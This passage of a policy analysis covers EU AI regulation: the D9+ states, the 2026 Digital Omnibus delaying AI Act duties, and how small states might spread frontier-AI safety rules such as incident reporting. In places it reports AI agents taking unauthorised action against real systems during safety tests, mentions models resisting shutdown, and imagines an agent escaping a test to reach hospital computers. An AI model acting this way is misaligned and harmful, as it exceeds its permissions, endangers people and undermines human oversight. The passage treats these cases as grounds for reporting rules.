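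The critics are right that the declaration itself probably changed little, since it did not oblige the governments that signed it to do anything. They are less persuasive about the summits as a whole, because the Seoul commitments gave the EU drafters a precedent and the British institute gave them trained people. The EU code now includes the idea, raised at Bletchley, that a model should have to pass a safety check before release. Under the code, a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The company still makes that judgement itself, but it must explain its reasons to a regulator.

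## Small EU states and the loosening of the AI Act

Four months after the EU code for general-purpose AI models appeared, the Commission proposed to delay or lighten many of the AI Act's other duties, and most of those changes became law in July 2026. A group of mostly small member states had been asking for lighter rules on AI since 2020. If they caused this change, they got their preference for less regulation adopted at EU level.

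### The D9+

The Digital 9+ (D9+) is an informal coalition of EU members that consider themselves digitally advanced. *D9+ Ministerial Meeting for Digital Technology and Connectivity in Amsterdam* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) traces it to a 2016 Swedish initiative, which followed a report naming nine EU members as digital frontrunners. *Ireland's AI and Digital Minister Niamh Smyth leads Irish delegation* (Ireland's Department of Enterprise) lists 13 current members. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden have been members from the start. Czechia and Poland joined in 2018, Spain and Portugal in 2019, and Slovenia in 2023.

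According to *Deregulatory avant-garde?* (Šitera and Eberle 2026), these countries share a view of themselves as small, open economies that can't match Germany's capacity to regulate and don't want a French-style industrial policy. Their companies depend on foreign markets and technology, so rules that raise costs or keep foreign suppliers out hurt them early. However, "small" doesn't fit Spain, which has about 49 million people, or Poland, which has about 37 million.

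The 13 D9+ members are too few to pass an EU law on their own, but if all of them opposed a proposal, they could usually block it, because the other 14 governments would be one short of the 15 that most EU laws need. They did not use this power against the AI Act. The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the final text in February 2024.

### What 14 governments asked for in 2020

*Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, is the best early record of what these governments wanted. It dates from October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Politico* reported that Denmark initiated it. All 12 D9+ members at the time signed it, along with Latvia and France. Mika Lintilä, the minister who had launched Finland's national AI programme, signed for Finland.

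The governments wanted the EU to make more use of soft law, such as self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label for trustworthy AI. The label would show buyers which products were secure and ethical, giving companies a commercial reason to do more than the law required. The governments also wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They said officials should judge risk by how likely and how serious the harm is, not just by sector and use, and that new duties should not overlap with existing ones.

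The 14 governments supported "a risk-based legislative framework" for dangers that existing law did not cover, and they described soft law as a supplement. They were arguing about how far a law should reach, and most of them probably expected one. Šitera and Eberle overstate this position when they present it as a call for soft law instead of the AI Act's binding approach.

The 2024 Act met some of these wishes. It imposes no new duties on most AI software and encourages voluntary codes of conduct for it, but it created no European label. It also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties if the provider shows that the system poses no significant risk. For example, hiring is on the list, but a program that only puts job applications into a standard format can be exempt.

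This exemption is the part of the AI Act most likely to have come from the 2020 paper. The Commission's proposal did not contain it. The member states added a version in their joint position of December 2022, when Czechia, which had signed the paper, held the Council presidency. But the Parliament wanted a similar exemption, and companies had complained from the beginning that the list was too broad, so the signatories were not the only possible source.

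### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals to simplify EU digital law. One dealt mainly with data and privacy, and the other with the AI Act.

The most important change was to the dates when the high-risk duties would start to apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and a year later to AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the Commission wanted to link these dates to the technical standards that companies need to comply. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and to AI in products 12 months after. At the latest, they would apply to stand-alone systems by 2 December 2027 and to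 AI in products by 2 August 2028.

Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the Council and the Parliament both preferred fixed dates. These gave companies certainty, but the two institutions chose the latest dates the Commission's plan allowed. Under that plan, hiring software would have had to comply by July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 January 2027. Now it has until December 2027, regardless of when the standards are confirmed.

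The later dates also exempt some systems even after the duties begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a system already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. If a company starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 without complying, but a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply in full.

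On other points, the two institutions were stricter than the Commission. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and the requirement to register systems that use the exemption from the high-risk list. The two institutions kept a weaker version of the duty and a simplified registration. They also shortened the extra time for older generative systems to start marking their output, and added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

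The procedure was quick by EU standards. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal in early May. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. By December 2026 the deadline for marking AI output had passed and the new ban was in effect, but the high-risk duties were still a year away. The rules for general-purpose AI models are largely unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only bought time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

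### The old requests and the new law

| Request of 2020 | AI Act of 2024 | After the changes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New rules only where existing law falls short | A general law on top of existing law | Same approach |
| High-risk AI as the exception | List of high-risk uses, with an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk | Narrower definition of safety components; simpler registration for exempted systems |
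| No overlapping requirements | Many products covered by both the Act and their own safety law | Machinery moved to its own law; Commission may limit duplicate duties for other products |
| More soft law and a voluntary EU label | Voluntary codes of conduct; no label | Still no label |
| Less legal uncertainty, especially for small firms | Some support and simpler procedures for small firms | Simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized firms; some help for slightly larger ones |
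| Nothing on dates | High-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

The changes to the AI Act match the 2020 paper most closely on overlapping rules. Machinery makers will follow one law instead of two, although the Commission must add comparable AI safety requirements to that law by August 2028. The paper's most distinctive idea, a voluntary label, was not adopted.

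The paper has no counterpart to the later dates, because in 2020 there was no law to delay. The D9+'s *Lisbon Declaration* (2025), issued a month before the Commission's proposal, does not ask for a delay either. The ministers wanted the coming Omnibus to be "ambitious" in cutting administrative burdens and did not mention the AI Act by name. Individual members had gone further. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, publicly called for a pause in June 2025.

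### A tipping point or a turning point

Šitera and Eberle call the Omnibus a tipping point, when small states that had long resisted digital regulation from a defensive position began to push openly for deregulation. Most reporting instead treated it as a sudden retreat under pressure from large states and companies.

In Šitera and Eberle's account, the sceptical governments could do little more than soften individual laws between 2019 and 2024, when the Commission was writing ambitious digital rules. The momentum for regulation faded at the end of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy raised late objections to the AI Act. From early 2025 the new Commission talked about "simplification" and could draw on years of criticism from the D9+. The small states then used this opportunity. Šitera and Eberle note that Sweden, Finland and Czechia supported the Omnibus most eagerly in the Council, under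 a Danish presidency, and that three Commissioners from small states presented it to the press: Henna Virkkunen of Finland, Michael McGrath of Ireland and Valdis Dombrovskis. They call Dombrovskis Estonian, but he is from Latvia, which is not in the D9+.

Czech policy on "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should control its own technology and rules, suggests how a small state can influence EU rules with little public debate. The Institute of International Relations Prague's *EU Digital Sovereignty in Central Europe* reports that Czech politicians hardly ever debated the idea. Czech officials disliked its protectionist versions, but instead of opposing them in public, they gradually recast the idea as "open strategic autonomy", which left room for free trade and foreign technology. Czechia could then support laws such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms,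 without giving up its old position. Officials also worked through quiet networks to lighten EU digital rules for small and medium-sized companies.

The D9+ now uses similar wording in its Lisbon declaration, which calls for "digital sovereignty in an open manner". But the Commission had used "open strategic autonomy" in its trade policy for years, so the qualification could have come from Brussels as easily as from Prague. Quiet influence is as difficult to rule out as it is to prove, because an official who gets a sentence removed in a working group may leave no public record.

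Some of the evidence also fits the argument badly. Šitera and Eberle say that the D9+ formed as a dissenting group during the negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, but negotiators reached a deal on that law in December 2015, and the D9+ dates from 2016. The group has also not always pressed for less regulation. Its *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), issued at a meeting in Dublin that April, praised the EU's lead in digital regulation and promised to work for its effective enforcement. Less than a year later, in Amsterdam, the ministers wanted to "simplify" and "deregulate", according to Agence Europe's *Thirteen EU member states want greater “simplification” and “deregulation” in digital sector*. That looks more like a change of position than the last step of a long campaign, though a minister can want both fewer rules and better enforcement of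 existing ones.

### Does a Commissioner's nationality matter?

Virkkunen's part in the Omnibus is weak evidence of D9+ influence, even though Finland belongs to the group and strongly supported the proposal. Commissioners must act independently and swear not to take instructions from any government, and the Commission decides collectively. Nearly half of all Commissioners come from D9+ countries, so it is unsurprising that two of the three presenters did.

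Still, governments choose whom to nominate, and many Commissioners hope for a job in national politics afterwards. In data on 141 important EU laws decided between 1996 and 2019, outcomes were somewhat closer to a government's position when the Commissioner handling the proposal came from its country. The data place each government's position and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and give more weight to issues the government cared about. The average weighted gap was 18.2 points for governments with a compatriot in charge and 20.7 for the rest. Adjusting for other influences, such as holding the Council presidency, left a difference of about 2.3 points.

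A Commissioner from the same country helped a government most when the government and the Commission disagreed, and when the Commissioner had been a national minister. Virkkunen had been a minister, but Finland and the Commission wanted much the same thing in 2025, so Finland had relatively little to gain from having her there. Governments can also do well without a well-placed Commissioner. When the EU opened its postal markets in 2008, the Irish Commissioner Charlie McCreevy led the work and Ireland got nearly everything it wanted, but Austria and Denmark did even better.

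Shared party membership may explain some of the agreement. Virkkunen, Dombrovskis and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, all belong to the centre-right European People's Party. So does Arba Kokalari of Sweden, one of the two members who steered the AI proposal through the Parliament. The other was Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). But in the data on the 141 laws, the advantage of a shared party disappears once policy field is taken into account.

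The same data support Šitera and Eberle on one point. Governments of populous countries were no more successful than others, so a large change in EU law does not have to come from Germany or France.

### Other explanations

The Trump administration attacked European digital rules and imposed tariffs on European goods in 2025. The final law still leaves the duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, many of them American, largely intact and does more for European manufacturers, so it does not look like a concession to Washington. The tariffs also broadened the D9+'s demands. CEPA's *Europe's Digital Leaders Call for Tech Sovereignty* describes how the group, which had asked for a pause on new digital rules, began to call for stronger European technology as well.

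The objections of 2023 showed that three large governments, those of France, Germany and Italy, were willing to reopen a nearly finished law. The three wanted companies that make general-purpose AI models to regulate themselves. Their objections weakened political support for the Act but did not supply the content of the later Omnibus, which mostly changed the rules for high-risk systems.

Germany's change of position in 2025 matters more. Šitera and Eberle themselves say that the new German government returned to a free-market approach and supported the Omnibus. Germany is also the EU's largest maker of machinery, the only product group that the final law removed from the Act's direct application. German interests are a more obvious explanation for that change than anything the D9+ wrote.

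Industry's influence is harder to separate from that of the D9+, because the two have worked side by side. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations across Europe, also favoured a voluntary label and a single set of safety rules for each product. In November 2020 the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE (2020) cited the 14 governments' paper to support its own position. When D9+ ministers met in Amsterdam in March 2025, business federations from 12 of their countries held a parallel meeting, and Virkkunen discussed both groups' statements with them, according to MKB-Nederland (2025). In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months as part of the Omnibus. That delay is much closer to the companies' request than to either the 2020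 paper or the Lisbon Declaration.

The Commission's wider agenda is probably the main reason the AI Act was loosened. In 2024, reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, warned that Europe was losing ground economically. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November. The Council's press release on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts ten packages since February 2025 that simplify EU law, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. A coalition of digital ministers can't have been behind all of these. In Amsterdam, the D9+ (2025) welcomed the Commission's competitiveness plan, which had already appeared that January.

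Technical standards and national authorities were also late, and the law itself gives this as the reason for moving the dates. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance required. Governments were partly responsible, since many, including Finland's, had missed the deadline for setting up supervision. Šitera and Eberle mention delaying implementation as one way for small states to resist EU rules, but large states were late too, and nothing shows that anyone was slow on purpose.

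Some delay would therefore very likely have come without the D9+. The coalition's support still mattered, because its 13 governments could have stopped the law in the Council. Instead, their ministers met in Luxembourg on 8 June 2026, the day before all the EU's telecoms ministers met, and called for the simplification to continue.

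## Whether small states can spread safety rules for frontier AI

The AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose AI models are among the few binding safety rules for frontier AI in force anywhere, and the 2026 changes left them largely unchanged. A small state that wants more such rules faces problems that hardly arose when Singapore wrote advice for businesses or Canada regulated its own civil service.

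### What changes when the rule is about frontier AI

A safety rule for frontier AI binds very few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers "AI middle powers", which have some influence on AI policy but host no frontier developer. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but by outside estimates neither company has trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. The paper also includes the UK, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In a country without a frontier developer, a strict rule meets little domestic opposition, but the government also has no such company to license, tax or inspect. The Dutch, by contrast, had a large chemical industry to consider when they negotiated over REACH, the EU's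 chemicals regulation.

Checking compliance with safety rules is also harder than reading a company's ethics policy, because nobody can tell from outside whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or resist a shutdown. Testers need early access, computing power and people who know how to draw out what a model can do. Independent evaluators report that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

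The states that host frontier AI companies can also resist safety rules. The United States can block an OECD text, decline to sign a declaration, as it did in Paris, or threaten a country that fines an American company. Singapore, by contrast, needed no consent from outside ASEAN to spread its framework within the bloc.

Finally, models change faster than laws and treaties. A list of dangerous capabilities or a computing threshold can be out of date within a year or two, though a principle such as accountability lasts longer. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and in that time developers have moved from chatbots to agents that act on their own. This weakens an early mover's usual advantage, because its text may be obsolete by the time a larger body is ready to borrow it.

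### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Peru and Singapore. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. They extracted every relevant provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who has the duty under each provision and how binding it is, and also noted when a full search found nothing. An AI model proposed many of the codings, a researcher checked each one against the original, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The study did not cover military AI.

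The paper identifies 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. By the paper's count, ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, but it names only nine. The UK has 44 provisions, more than any other country except Australia, and 12 of them are binding. All 12 are in laws on online safety and policing, and none imposes a duty on the maker of a general-purpose AI model.

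The problem is clearest in the 136 provisions on testing, 90 of which let a company or agency assess itself. Six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract lists only the EU's, but its detailed findings include South Korea's. Most provisions name a type of test but set no pass mark.

The study was not designed to trace who copied whom, so it mostly identifies similarities between rules without showing how they spread. It does show that other jurisdictions took up the EU's list of high-risk uses, but that none has adopted its separate category of general-purpose AI models by name. South Korea comes closest, with a training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's, and two further conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore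 be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

An expert told the researchers that Chile's government had closely modelled its revised AI bill on the EU's law. Universities, companies and campaigners opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The British idea of a safety institute has spread much more successfully, though the institutes have no enforcement powers. For incident reporting, several countries adapted their own regulators' practices instead of foreign ones. Korea, for example, uses a channel that its financial supervisor already ran for banks.

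Institutes and vocabulary have spread more easily than duties on developers. Some of the similarity arises because the researchers built their categories from EU, OECD and G7 texts. The count of binding provisions may also understate the rules' effect in practice, since a Japanese expert said companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### Brokers, first adopters and leverage

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues ambitiously that countries between the great powers can gain influence by running the tests, audits and certification of AI models. Even developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches an answer, so regulators have to rely on these procedures, much as they approve medicines after trials without always knowing why the medicines work. The United States and China can't reliably check each other's models or promises, which leaves room for a country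 that both trust.

Tran calls such countries technological swing states and discusses South Korea, Singapore and India. They can delay commitments to keep their options open, side with one power on only some subjects, or translate between rival sets of rules. Singapore's 2025 conference, where American and Chinese researchers agreed on research priorities, is a good example of the last. Certifying a frontier model would require much more cooperation, because the company has to give the certifier access, and there is little sign that Washington or Beijing would accept Singapore's certification.

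In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, a Clingendael Institute study advising the Dutch foreign ministry, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) suggest that the Netherlands could become a centre for the legal side of AI governance, since The Hague already hosts the International Court of Justice and the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It could also be a neutral place to discuss risks, as it was in 2023 when it co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI. The assets they list include their own institute's diplomatic academy. They present Singapore as a model of how to use limited resources, but advise the Dutch to start from their own interests. They call the study exploratory and think it is too early to judge most of the policies it describes. None of their proposals would let the Netherlands impose binding rules on AI developers.

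A state can also try to lead by example. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) want the UK to set up a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which could show other democracies how to manage the risks. But they think Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. If they are right, Finland certainly lacks these advantages too.

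In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects using middle powers to influence how American companies build their models. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU code is effective on paper. But if a duty became burdensome, he expects the developer to ask the US government for help, and European governments to back down for fear of retaliation. He expects treaties to do no better, because no American government would let other countries decide its AI policy. Leicht thinks foreign technology rules worked best when mid-level officials could negotiate them with little political attention, and AI now gets a lot of it.

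He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American safety advocates have to answer the charge of importing European rules, while advocates elsewhere lose credibility by asking their governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. He would rather they worked on defences against misuse and on protecting their economies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

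Events since January have tested this argument only in part. The AI Act's enforcement framework took effect in August, as Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than Leicht's essay would lead one to expect, but answering questions takes developers little effort. A harder test will come when the Commission orders a large American developer to change or withdraw a model. Leicht's practical advice is also less of a departure than it sounds. He wants middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI, and Schwab and colleagues point out that most of what these countries have written already concerns that.

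Leicht's case is strongest against rules that would stop or delay a model, and weaker against rules that only require information. Developers already collect much of this information, and California's law makes the largest of them publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. If a foreign rule requires something similar, these companies have less reason to ask the US government to intervene.

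Others would try to change the balance of power. In an interview published by Reed, Leicht proposes that allied middle powers build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. A small state could only be a junior partner. Forethought suggests bargaining with the United States so that any future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It argues that the United States would give up little it wants. A small state would still need something to offer in return and a way to check that the promise was kept.

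### The relay through Brussels

A small EU member that lacks leverage over AI companies may be able to influence them by shaping EU law. This depends on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. Foreign companies follow EU rules to sell in a large market, and many then find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Other governments may also write similar laws. The EU's data protection law is the standard example of both. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* quotes the Council of the EU saying in 2024 that the AI Act could also set a global standard.

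*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 chapter by Mok, gives political reasons why the effect is weaker this time. The United States and China treat AI as a contest and support their own companies with subsidies and export controls. Many other countries want their own models and data rules. Inside Europe, companies and governments, especially in France and Germany, have complained that the Act is too burdensome.

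The economic objection is that companies can follow Europe's AI rules without doing the same elsewhere. To follow the data protection law, companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, so a weaker system for other countries would then have saved them nothing. The expensive part of AI is the model, which can be the same everywhere. In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) explains that a developer preparing its first safety report for the AI Office can write one for Europe alone or one that other regulators can also use. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, writing only for Europe is cheap because a company can give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum.

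Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU requires changes to the model itself and specifies them early enough. Suppose the EU required a model to refuse requests for help with dangerous viruses. The developer would have to train and test for that, and would probably sell the safer model everywhere rather than maintain two. If the EU only required a report on how the developer had tested for the danger, the developer could send it only to Brussels. Iradukunda argues in a 2025 paper, which Schwab and colleagues cite, that the measures in the EU code require changes to the model itself, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it.

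Leicht agrees with Iradukunda on this point. He thinks that making separate products for separate markets is impractical, so a strict condition for selling in Europe would affect development everywhere, but he doubts that the EU could enforce it. The economic objection therefore applies to paperwork requirements, which are easy to enforce but may stay in Europe, while the political objection applies to required changes to the model, which would spread but are more likely to provoke Washington.

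For a small state, the first step of the relay is uncertain too, as the Dutch found with REACH. States outside the EU have even less influence because they have no vote on EU law. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) advises the EU to build a shared alternative to the American and Chinese models with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore, which would give those countries a larger role. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though its independence rules say they are not responsible for the content. The paper recommends combining moderate state control with more competition, which differs considerably from a plan for stricter safety rules.

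### A small state that wants incident reports

Norland, the imaginary country of four million introduced at the beginning, illustrates how these problems interact. Suppose it belongs to both the EU and the OECD and wants a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. Under the OECD's definition, an incident is serious only if it causes grave harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. If engineers stop an agent before it causes such harm, the event is a near miss, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding rule that requires anyone to report it.

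Norland could take its idea to several places:

| Forum | What it could produce | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Norland's own parliament | A binding law for one small market | Companies that ignore it or stop selling there |
| EU | A binding duty on companies that sell in the EU | The Commission's refusal to propose it; too few votes in the Council or Parliament |
| OECD | A voluntary common form | An objection from any member, including the United States |
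| Network of safety institutes | Shared ways of recording incidents | A lack of agreement among the institutes |
| UN General Assembly | A non-binding resolution | Refusal by the host states to act on it |

The EU is the best choice because, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes, an EU regulation binds private companies directly, unlike other international instruments. The EU also has part of the rule already. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" or risk a fine. The law doesn't set a deadline in days, but the code of practice does for companies that sign it. The code also mentions near misses, but it lets developers decide which ones matter enough to report. No body in the study is responsible for combining reports from different developers to see whether the same failure keeps occurring.

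Norland should therefore ask for these missing pieces rather than a new law. Reopening the AI Act straight after the Digital Omnibus would also be unwise, since governments that want fewer rules could use the opportunity to weaken the existing ones. The next revision of the code is a better place to start. If the new wording works, the Commission can later propose adding it to the Act.

The best person to carry the idea would probably be an engineer from Norland's cybersecurity agency who has spent years handling reports of hacked networks. Norland could second this engineer to the AI Office, which Iradukunda considers short of resources. The engineer would need to arrive before anyone has outlined the revision, unlike the Dutch chemicals expert, who came too late for the White Paper. Because the engineer would have to serve the Commission, the idea has to be one that the AI Office would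 want anyway. A second official could work on the OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary list of 29 criteria for what an incident report should contain.

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found state both a period and a consequence, two of them from the EU and one a rule for Brazil's courts. Norland's first draft could fill in all four on a single page:

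- **Addressee:** the AI Office, which must pass a summary to national authorities and warn other developers if they may have the same fault.
- **Trigger:** any serious incident as the OECD defines it, and any case in which a model gets past the limits of a test and reaches a real system, even if nobody is hurt.
- **Period:** a short first notice within 72 hours, as the Brazilian court rule and EU data protection law require, and a full report later.
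- **Consequence:** the AI Act's existing fines for companies that hide an incident, and no extra penalty for reporting one. A committee of India's central bank recommended similar tolerance to encourage early disclosure.

The draft should also use the terms of California's law where possible, so that a developer can adapt one report for both. That will take some work, because the Californian and EU rules define the harms differently.

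The United States can't formally block any of this in the EU, but it could threaten tariffs, and companies could decline to sign the revised code, as Meta did with the first one. Inside the EU, a united D9+ could usually block a later change to the law. Norland's best answer is that reports are a small burden and warn other developers. Having two or three D9+ members as sponsors from the start would help, preferably including one with a large technology sector.

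If an agent broke out of a test at an American laboratory on a Monday in 2028 and reached a hospital's computers before staff stopped it, success might mean that the AI Office heard by Thursday and warned the other developers, and that one of them found the same fault in its own model. A new paragraph in the code would only be a step towards that. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because a low count can mean either that models are safe or that companies aren't reporting incidents. For Norland to claim an upload, the files would also have to show that the near-miss clause first appeared in its draft and that no other government or company was already asking for it.

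An incident report would probably not be shared outside Europe, since a developer can send it to the AI Office and nobody else. The monitoring that detects incidents might extend further, because a company is unlikely to watch its European tests and ignore the others. Outside the EU, Norland would have to use its existing powers. It could make incident reports a condition of government purchases, as Japan's procurement guideline does, or have its financial supervisor require them from banks. These rules mostly cover organisations that use a model, which might never learn of a failure inside the laboratory. A non-member could also collect reports of incidents in the EU code's categories and share them with the AI Office, which can demand answers from developers.

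### Openings in late 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives small states a new place to bring evidence. Costa Rica, which has about five million people, co-led the negotiations on its design with Spain. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI without prescribing policy, and present their findings to a regular UN dialogue open to all governments.

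The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, but it has no veto there, so the panel went ahead. The UN is therefore a better forum than the OECD for establishing facts when the United States objects, though not for changing what companies do. Norland could still ask the panel to assess how often near misses occur, and its finding would carry more weight in Brussels than a paper from Norland's ministry.

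South Korea could help spread safety rules through its reporting requirements. When Schwab and colleagues finished their study, the Korean government was consulting on detailed rules for operators of models above its computing threshold, which might add some reporting duties. If Korea and the EU required the same information on the same form, developers would have a reason to use that form in other countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with binding duties for AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July.

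A law in the United States would give small states their most important opening, because it would end the host state's refusal. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. The drafters of such a law could take definitions, deadlines and forms from rules already in use elsewhere. But small states have no vote in Congress, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".
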